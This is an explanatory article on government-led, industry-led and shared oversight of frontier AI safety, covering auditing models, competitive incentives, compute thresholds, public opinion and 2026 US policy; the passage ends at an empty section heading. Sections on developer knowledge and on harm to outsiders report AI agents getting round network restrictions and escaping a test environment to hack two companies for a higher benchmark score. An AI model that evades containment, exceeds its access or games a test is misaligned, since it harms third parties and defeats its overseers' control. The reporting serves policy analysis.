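# Government-led, industry-led and shared oversight of AI safety

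## What is AI safety oversight, and who can carry it out?

AI safety oversight means setting safety requirements for AI models, checking whether the companies that build them comply, and acting when they do not. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few developers that train them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The large-scale dangers that concern lawmakers are help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. A public body can carry out oversight, the developers can do it themselves, or the two can share it with universities, civil society and independent testers.

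Oversight covers at least five tasks: writing the requirements, measuring the model, verifying the measurement, deciding whether to release the model, and punishing breaches. It helps to consider these tasks separately, because a person can want the state to punish breaches and companies to do the measuring without contradicting themselves.

Five organisations come up again and again:

- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.
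- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models for the British state.
- CAISI, its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by autumn 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).
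- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which leading developers work out and publish shared safety practices.
- METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is an external evaluator: it tests models and reviews safety work from outside both the developers and the government.

### One model, from training to release

Some requirements have to be in place before a developer starts training a model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a legal paper on frontier regulation, explains that these requirements cannot depend on the model's capabilities, because capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. Lawmakers have mostly relied instead on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. The EU AI Act has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had one of 10<sup>26</sup>, so a model trained with 3 ×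 10<sup>25</sup> operations is above the European threshold but below the American one. Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, so *From Principles to Rules* treats the threshold as a first filter, with a proper risk assessment to follow.

A legislature, an agency, an industry body or the developer itself can write the safety rules that Model X must meet. Developers already publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of rules, including six US state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine contain the same four duties: adopt a safety framework, publish it (often with parts blacked out), assess the model's risks, and reduce them. A law of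 this kind requires the developer to have a policy but lets the developer decide much of what it says, so the state and the developer both help write the rules.

Governments leave large gaps in their AI rules partly because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can regulate it, which is known as the pacing problem. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes companies releasing new capabilities to the public faster than policymakers can react.

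Once training ends, someone must find out what Model X can do. An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It may be a fixed set of questions, an attempt by specialists to provoke dangerous behaviour, or a study of whether people get further on a harmful task with the model than without it. The developer's own staff can run all of these, and so can METR, UK AISI or CAISI if the developer gives them access.

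That proviso matters a great deal. The Associated Press draws the comparison with cars, which a US federal agency crash-tests, publishing the data and setting national standards. The agency can buy a car to test, but before release Model X exists only on computers that the developer controls. This is a case of information asymmetry, in which the developer knows far more about its model than the body meant to oversee it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access that any ordinary user has, and only a select few had earlier or greater access.

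The developer's own knowledge also has limits. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) got round network restrictions inside OpenAI between May and July 2026. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. An overseer who asked the company in June might have received an honest but wrong answer. The episode also happened during training and testing, which counts against oversight that begins only at release.

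Suppose the developer reports that Model X gave no useful help with dangerous pathogens in 500 trials. That result is a measurement. Verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Here, a verifier would check whether the testers tried hard enough, whether anyone softened or left out bad results, and whether customers get the same version that the testers had. An audit goes further and checks the developer's controls and claims against a stated standard.

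*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of auditor: the developer's own staff, a firm that the developer picks and pays, a firm that a public body appoints, and the public body itself. A firm that the developer picks can hire and reassign staff quickly, but it has a reason to be lenient because it wants the next contract. A public body has fewer such conflicts of interest but less room to adapt.

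Stein and colleagues examined who carries out audits in nine regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, finance and medical software. They split each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The study did not measure how well the audits work, so it does not establish that the aviation arrangement is better.

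Researchers disagree about what this means for Model X. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the tests that carry the gravest risks and need access to the model's inner workings. They would leave audits of company governance and security to a private market under public oversight. Brundage and colleagues would have private firms do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent work. Their reason is that most governments find it hard to hire and keep enough experts, and to keep up with new kinds of model.

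Once the test results are in, someone has to decide whether to release Model X. Outsiders mostly have no part in this decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them; at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The developer may choose to share the decision. OpenAI's 2023 plan, as Narayanan and colleagues summarise it, gave a role to a Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. A state could also take over the decision by requiring a licence to develop or deploy frontier models, one of the options that Anderljung and colleagues (2023) list in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

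Some decisions about permission remain after a model is released. A bank, for example, still has to decide whether to let Model X move customers' money. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes the power to release a dangerous capability from the power to authorise a particular use of it, and warns policymakers against treating duties on the developer as a complete substitute for control over use.

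When a developer is found to have skipped a test it had promised to run, the consequences depend on whether a law required the test. If the promise was a voluntary commitment, meaning one that no law required, the developer faces bad publicity and perhaps a lost contract or pressure from its partners. If a statute required the test, a regulator with the right powers can investigate and fine the company, and under a licensing system it could withdraw the licence. The effect of these powers depends on the regulator's willingness to use them. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Critics raised a related fear about CAISI, a testing centre with no power to fine anyone, when its officials began reporting informally to the White House in November 2026. According to the Associated Press, the critics feared that the government might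 alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry.

### From state command to voluntary rules

Arrangements for oversight form a range, according to who holds the five tasks. At one end is state command, in which a public body sets the requirements and can compel developers to obey. At the other are purely voluntary rules, which developers write for themselves and can drop. Between them lies supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body writes and enforces binding rules that a public agency can approve, change or reject. In pure form the three would look like this:

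| Task | State command | Supervised self-regulation | Voluntary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirement | Legislature or agency | Industry body, subject to the agency's approval | Each developer, or developers together |
| Measuring the model | Government laboratory | Developer, or a tester that the industry body accepts | Developer, plus anyone it invites |
| Verifying the measurement | Government inspectors | Industry body, with the agency checking its work | Nobody, unless the developer asks for it |
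| Deciding on release | Agency, through a licence | Developer, within the industry body's rules | Developer |
| Punishing breaches | Agency or court | Industry body first, with the agency behind it | Customers, partners and public opinion |

Few real oversight systems are purely government-led or industry-led. Aviation combines government regulation with self-certification by manufacturers. Brundage and colleagues take the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification, where the authorities deferred too much to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. In financial auditing, private firms examine the accounts, while public authorities set and enforce the rules.

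The same mixture appears in the rules that governments are now writing for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places such as Canada, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 136 provisions it counts, most (90) rely on companies to assess themselves, 30 allow an independent third party to do the assessment, and 30 require a national authority to do it. These categories overlap because some instruments offer a choice. Another 23 provisions set up safety institutes, standards programmes and the like without requiring anyone to use a particular check.

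Most countries seem weak in verification and punishment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information. It found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That figure is rough because public documents can miss work that agencies don't publicise, but it is consistent with the count of provisions.

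*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are running, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of the four scenarios it considers. It finds three mechanisms structurally blocked in that scenario because each needs a trusted third party to certify that a claim is true, and the industry has no independent certifier. Self-regulation comes out ahead only in keeping a model's written reasoning in a form that people can monitor. Anderljung and colleagues similarly judged in 2023 that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models. They added that voluntary schemes often serve as the foundation for later regulation, and that regulators commonly borrow the private sector's expertise and resources.

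### The balance since 2023

In 2023 the state looked likely to take the lead. OpenAI was calling for licences for powerful models, the EU was reworking its AI Act to cover them, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, as CSIS recounts. American politicians then backed away from the strictest designs. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut models down, and the laws that California and New York adopted in 2025 rely much more on disclosure. President Trump's administration set out to remove regulation, and the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. American policy wavered in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly explored a government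 review of the most capable models before release, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. The American institute, now called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that had agreed to let it test their models early. On 29 September the vice president was still praising working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. That day six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which they are to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

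## Why put the state in charge?

Four arguments support government-led oversight. First, an AI accident can hurt people who never dealt with the company behind it. Second, a company that takes precautions can lose out to a rival that doesn't. Third, only a state has the power to force a company to stop and access to classified intelligence about who might misuse a model. Fourth, elected officials should make the decisions that put the whole public at risk, because voters can remove them.

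*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, was an early argument for government-led oversight. It proposed that governments have safety standards written, make developers report what they were building, and enforce the standards. It recommended licences only for the riskiest activities, and only if milder rules looked inadequate.

### Harm to people outside the company

Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction a negative externality. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had decided how secure to make the testing environment, and other companies bore part of the harm when that security failed.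 A developer that can ignore such harm will spend too little on preventing it.

The usual remedy is liability. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes will consider that damage when it plans. This works only if the company can pay. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm (the figures are invented). The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If a $3 billion safeguard would remove the risk, society should want the developer to buy it, even though the developer would save money on average by going without it.

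Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the damages a court awards. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that AI companies will discount the risk of catastrophe because they couldn't pay for the damage. He also doubts that insurance can fill the gap. In the United States, the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government has to provide another tier above that. Courts could instead award heavy damages for near misses, which a company could afford to pay, but Thomas objects that someone must first define a near miss and set the damages, and legislation and court precedent both move slowly.

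Liability can still be useful. OpenAI could presumably compensate another company for a break-in, and a court can award damages without having foreseen the danger. But liability is inadequate when the harm is too large to pay for or money can't undo it. A model can also spread so widely that no court order could recover every copy. Meta released an early language model, LLaMa, to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites, according to *Frontier AI Regulation*.

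So there is a good case for requirements that apply before release. The case for making them strict is weaker, because the benefits of AI also reach people outside the company. A regulator that holds up a useful medical model for a year harms patients who had no part in the decision. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges this and warns against overregulation as well as against moving too slowly.

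### Competition and the careful company

A developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for the next model. Thomas blames this pressure for OpenAI's decision to spend less time on testing before release and Anthropic's decision to drop a safety pledge.

An example with invented payoffs illustrates the problem. Two firms are about to release models, and each can test its model properly or skip the tests. Each cell lists Firm A's profit first.

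| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **Firm A skips** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If Firm B tests, Firm A earns 14 by skipping and 10 by testing. If Firm B skips, Firm A earns 7 by skipping and 4 by testing. Skipping is therefore Firm A's dominant strategy, meaning it earns more whatever Firm B does. Firm B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested. This situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, can arise even when both firms care about safety.

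A regulator could change these payoffs by fining firms that skip testing. Skipping gains a firm 4 when its rival tests and 3 when its rival skips, so an expected penalty above 4 makes testing the better choice in both cases. With an expected penalty of 3.5, a firm would still skip if its rival tested (10.5 against 10), but would test if its rival skipped (4 against 3.5).

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine has to be above 16 for the expected penalty to exceed 4. The cheating firm earns only 14, so it couldn't pay that fine without other assets, and deterrence would fail for the same reason that liability does. If the regulator caught half of all breaches, a fine above 8 would be enough. Better inspection can therefore replace a larger fine, and large fines may change very little if there are no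 inspectors.

Two reasonably patient firms can hold each other to testing without a regulator, because they meet again with every new model and each can threaten to punish the other for skipping. Suppose that each firm tests until the other skips, and then never tests again. Let *w* be the weight that a firm gives to profit in the next round compared with profit now. Testing forever is worth 10 + 10*w* + 10*w*<sup>2</sup> + …, or 10/(1 − *w*). Skipping is worth 14 now and 7 in every later round, or 14 + 7*w*/(1 − *w*). Testing is at least as good when 10 ≥ 14(1 − *w*) + 7*w*, which means when *w* is 4/7 or more.

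They can do so only if each can see what the other does. A firm can see when its rival releases a model, but not how hard the rival tested it. If each firm notices only one breach in four, each has to give the future a weight of at least 16/19, or about 0.84. A firm will give the future less weight if it believes that the next model might settle the race. The threat is also unpleasant for the public, because the punishment for one firm skipping its tests is that both skip them from then on.

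The payoffs are open to challenge. If customers avoided untested models, the firm that skipped testing might earn less than 10 instead of 14, and two firms that were already testing would have no reason to stop. There is also some evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always determine what developers do. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own model training after the July break-ins, which is hard to explain if developers fear only falling behind. But a pause after an embarrassing incident is weaker evidence than consistent care beforehand would be.

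People inside the companies mostly describe the situation as the table does. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the number of signatories at 1,224. The signatories wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

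They made the fairly modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. As The Decoder pointed out, they didn't ask for a pause, only for the ability to slow development if necessary, and they disagreed among themselves about other things. The statement is good evidence that insiders see a dilemma no company can escape alone, but much weaker evidence that they want a national regulator with inspectors and fines.

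The signatories' mention of countries matters because a national regulator can change incentives only for the firms it can regulate. Governments can face the same dilemma as firms. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. The competition argument is ultimately an argument for an agreement between states, with national rules as one part of it.

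The state has a part to play even when AI developers coordinate among themselves. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws doubt that their own laws are enough. In a September 2026 letter, they called on developers to work together on the pace of development, because they thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so they may need the government's permission to coordinate. They also need a way to stop a member from resigning when it faces a penalty, and only a law can make membership compulsory.

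### The power to compel

*Frontier AI Regulation* lists powers a public authority could have over a developer: to demand information, inspect sites, require audits, fine the company, name it publicly and shut it out of the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can already bar people from serving as directors of public companies. An industry body can have such powers only if the state delegates them.

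Fines and bans mostly come after a breach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could compel developers to act earlier, with requirements that tighten as models become more dangerous. A developer would first have to tell the government about a planned training run. Later it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those prepared by nuclear plant operators. Eventually it might need approval before starting the run. Similarly, reporting requirements for large data centres could expand to include inspections, and developers that at first only had to share test results could later need the regulator's permission to release a model.

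Belfield would enforce all this by controlling access to chips. Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips in one place, and a government could refuse to let a company accumulate them unless it complied. Unlike a fine, this restriction doesn't depend on what the company can afford to pay, and it takes effect before any harm is done. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the computing power that frontier models need, or if training could be spread across many sites.

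The state also has access to secret intelligence. A developer that tests whether its model helps with a pathogen has to guess who might want that help, while an intelligence agency may know which groups are looking for it. Intelligence agencies can also help protect models from theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. In September 2024 no AI company met the third level, so none could be confident of stopping criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff. He expects that companies trying to reach the top two levels, which require withstanding a hostile state, may need advice and support from their own country's security agencies.

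The state's access to classified intelligence is a reason to involve it in AI oversight, but a weak reason to put it in charge. An agency can brief a company's security staff without having power over what the company releases. Secrecy also makes it harder to hold the state to account. If officials block a model because of classified intelligence, neither the developer nor the public can easily tell whether the decision was right.

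The American government has already stopped models without a new AI law. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) describe how the Trump administration used its export authority to impose what they call a "kill switch" on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. They regard this authority as opaque and almost unlimited, and fear that an administration that keeps it will bypass whatever framework Congress passes. The episode leaves little doubt that a state can compel a developer, but it does not show that the state will do so for good reasons and with enough technical knowledge.

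### Democratic authority

Tests can help estimate the risk of an AI disaster, but they can't determine how much risk people should accept in exchange for benefits such as faster medical research. At present, AI developers largely make that decision. Their executives answer to boards and investors, not to most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe.

Beier and MacCarthy conclude that Congress should set the policy, with civil society taking part. Under their plan every frontier model would need a government licence. Independent auditors would check the model against standards from a neutral technical agency, and an audit would count as approved if the government didn't respond within a set time. The last provision protects developers from a regulator that simply sits on an application. (The Brookings Institution, which published the proposal, discloses that Google is a donor.)

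State involvement doesn't by itself make a decision legitimate. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates existing arrangements by standards from political theory. To count as legitimate, an institution must give reasons that the people bound by its decisions could reasonably accept. Accountability requires being able to see what the overseen party did, make that party justify itself to a competent body, and impose consequences.

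Two of his cases involve public institutions, and he rates them very differently. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates AI in medical devices, gets the top rating for accountability because it publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and can withdraw a product. American courts that use software to predict reoffending do worse on both standards. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult one such program, with restrictions, although the court couldn't check the program's secret method. Rost did all the ratings himself and offers them as hypotheses, so they shouldn't carry too much weight. Still, the comparison suggests that a frontier regulator would need to see the evidence and explain its decisions before it could claim much more authority than the companies have.

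Thomas cites a finding that 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows. The figure comes from a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, but didn't ask which rules. When asked who should write the rules, people could give more than one answer; 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and only 16% would let each company write its own. For safety tests before release, 72% wanted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company.

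Poll answers change when voters must choose between government and industry. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Respondents also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%, though only half of those under 35 did. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, which makes the sample less reliable than a random one. A month earlier, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported a poll that let voters assign responsibility to several parties, in which 54% gave a great deal of it to the technology industry and 51% to the federal government.

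Americans broadly support binding rules for AI, but they don't appear to want the government to do all the work itself. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk. But in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the public most trusted independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate AI. Confidence in the government also seems to depend partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

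### When developers ask for regulation

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents for the handful of companies that build the most capable models. He said OpenAI would support state laws and work with other developers on voluntary standards until Congress acted.

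A developer might support regulation because it is right or because it is profitable. In the two-firm example, these motives can't be told apart because a binding rule raises each firm's profit from 7 to 10, so even a purely selfish firm would ask for one. This self-interest is harmless because the public also gains. Support for rules that burden competitors more than the company itself would be worrying.

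OpenAI's terms, as Lehane describes them, would exempt startups and small developers, which doesn't look like an attempt to keep newcomers out. Thomas also doubts that compliance costs could protect the leading companies much, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing. But among those companies, a rule favours whichever ones already comply. Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent subject for industry standards, describes the monitoring OpenAI has already built, and hopes that the company's own framework for reporting incidents will inform federal policy.

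The timing also gives some grounds for suspicion, because a company that expects new rules anyway has good reason to help write them. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later it asked California to add to its AI safety law, a request that Fortune (2026) saw as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. In September it endorsed four more California bills, after the legislature had already passed them. Lehane admits that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. By then, as Reuters noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), incidents involving OpenAI's agents and other companies' models had prompted calls for tighter regulation.

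The employees' statement raises the same difficulty, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape its wording. Industry support is also not new. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Still, developers know the pressures on them better than outsiders do, and OpenAI gives up a useful defence against regulation when it concedes that voluntary commitments aren't enough. The concession is fair evidence that competition is a real problem, but very weak evidence about which rules would solve it, because OpenAI would be subject to those rules. Its support would be much more persuasive for a requirement that it didn't already meet, or that would burden it more than its rivals.

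## Why leave the lead with industry?

Twenty days after OpenAI called for mandatory rules, President Trump praised the opposite approach. After meeting technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, he said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

Several arguments support leaving the lead with developers. Developers know most about their own models, and they can change their rules in weeks, while a statute takes years. Laws written early may lock in the wrong test. Compliance costs can slow useful work and protect the largest companies from competition. A national law applies only within that country, while a company's policy can apply wherever it sells. Critics of state oversight also warn of regulatory capture, although self-regulation carries that risk too.

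### Who wants industry to lead?

Hardly anyone asks for no rules at all. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), comes close. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes it as generally opposed to AI regulation. Yet an affiliated group has paid for advertisements supporting a single federal regime that would override state laws.

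Others want developers to govern themselves, with encouragement from the government. The Accord takes this approach, as does Alina Polyakova, who heads the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. In *How — and who — should govern AI?* (June 2026), she argued that governments have limited ability to regulate AI, and that the future may lie in "bottom-up governance", which companies build into the models themselves.

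A third group wants industry to write the rules under public supervision. Walker (2026), writing for Google in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, rejects both over-regulation and no regulation, and proposes an industry-backed standards body with federal oversight. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, by Eastland and Cook, reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that opt in.

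The Trump administration has moved between these positions. Its June 2026 order asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, but expressly ruled out its use to create a licensing requirement, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. That month the administration also imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models. In July it considered an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but by August the draft order for an industry self-regulator had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

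### Developers know most

A developer's staff have seen a model's failed tests and unreleased versions. Governments struggle to hire people with that experience. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The article also says that CAISI has a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, another think tank, thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan.

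This shortage may have contributed to the dispute over Anthropic's models. Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The government and the industry had no agreed scale for judging when a jailbreak is serious enough to cause alarm, and the government responded with export controls. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common scale might have prevented this. Anthropic temporarily disabled two models, and OpenAI made significant changes to another at the government's request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, though they had an interest in saying so.

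Industry's knowledge is a reason to let it lead only if the government can't obtain that knowledge, but the government can hire specialists, pay outside testers and order companies to disclose what they know. CAISI supposedly lacks $69 million a year, much less than the $125 million that Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports is behind Leading the Future. Even with more money, a government laboratory would still need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

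A company can also understand its model well and still judge other people's safety poorly. The company that best understands a worrying test result also stands to lose the most by delaying the model. Its knowledge is a good reason to have its staff help design and run the tests, but not to let it decide alone whether the results are good enough.

### Rules that can change in weeks

A developer that discovers a new danger can change its safety framework without waiting for a vote. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI safety law despite years of attempts by both parties. Polyakova thinks a faster legislature wouldn't help much, because legislators can't foresee what AI will be able to do. In her view, AI outgrew the EU AI Act within two years.

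But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can tighten them. The speed argument depends on companies doing the right thing under competitive pressure, and Anthropic has already dropped one safety pledge.

Governments can also act quickly when they don't need a new statute. Trump's June order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The export controls on Anthropic came even faster. Companies disliked this approach because nobody could predict what officials would demand next, and Representative Josh Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process. A legislature could reduce the trade-off between speed and predictability by setting basic duties in statute and letting an agency revise the technical details.

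### How a legal test goes out of date

Compute thresholds illustrate the pacing problem. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied its reporting duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the threshold would have become outdated anyway.

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ball put the improvement in algorithms at around 400% a year. If this means only a fourfold gain each year, and the rate holds steady, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023 would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later and about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in October 2025. A developer could then build an equally capable, and equally dangerous, model with one-sixteenth of the computing and stay far below the threshold.

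The other reason is a change in how developers train models. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 introduced the public to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Their developers started with an ordinary language model and added large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Such models also improve when they use more computing for each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ball says many thresholds from before this change would have missed reasoning models, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

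A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models above it. A rule meant for a few giant developers gradually extends to smaller ones, even if models of that size are no longer unusually dangerous.

All this shows that compute is a poor proxy for danger, but a government can choose a different test. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models, so that the rules covered all their models and internal practices. The June 2026 order relies on capability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the classified cyber tests to decide which models it covers. Beier and MacCarthy also call compute thresholds arbitrary, but they place exclusive self-regulation "somewhere between naïveté and hubris". They would focus on measurable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

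Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a compute threshold may still be useful as a first filter, provided that the threshold can be changed and that falling below it doesn't count as proof of safety.

### The cost of complying

Government rules can burden small developers more than large ones. Suppose testing and paperwork cost a developer $5 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 25% of the budget of a startup with $20 million to spend. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

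A law can exempt startups, so this argument applies mainly to laws with poorly designed exemptions. An exemption based on a fixed amount of compute would shrink over time, for the reason Ball gives. One based on a company's size or revenue would protect small firms better, but a small firm with a very dangerous model might escape the rules.

Delay is a more serious problem, because exempting startups doesn't help people waiting for a useful product from a large company. Polyakova blames Europe's focus on risk for slower adoption of AI, weaker European developers and American firms' reluctance to offer their products there, but she gives no figures. She also says that AI leadership depends on training data, energy, data centres, chips and talent, so Europe's difficulties could have several causes besides regulation.

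Opponents of regulation also point to China. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American systems. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advises Trump, attributed this to America "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models. But America had no licensing law at the time, and Kimi K3 was probably in development for much longer than the one month of export controls, which can hardly explain it. The companies' complaint about unpredictable officials was more convincing. Uncertainty also costs companies money, and a clear law could reduce it.

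### Policies that cross borders

A company can apply the same safeguards to its customers in Kenya, Canada and Japan without waiting for three legislatures to agree. Polyakova says that the limits and permissions developers build into AI systems already shape how people around the world use them.

However, a company's policy covers only its own models. Anthropic's safety framework, for example, does not bind Moonshot. The argument for leaving the lead with industry holds only if every developer of a dangerous model has a good policy, which competition makes difficult.

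National laws have limits too, but a country with a large market can impose conditions on anyone who wants to sell there. Polyakova complains that European rules discourage American firms from offering their products in Europe, which implies that those rules influence decisions made in California. States can also negotiate with one another, and she describes a tentative agreement between the United States and China to discuss safe AI development. Companies can support such an agreement, but they can't bind a foreign government or its developers to it.

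### How companies influence their regulators

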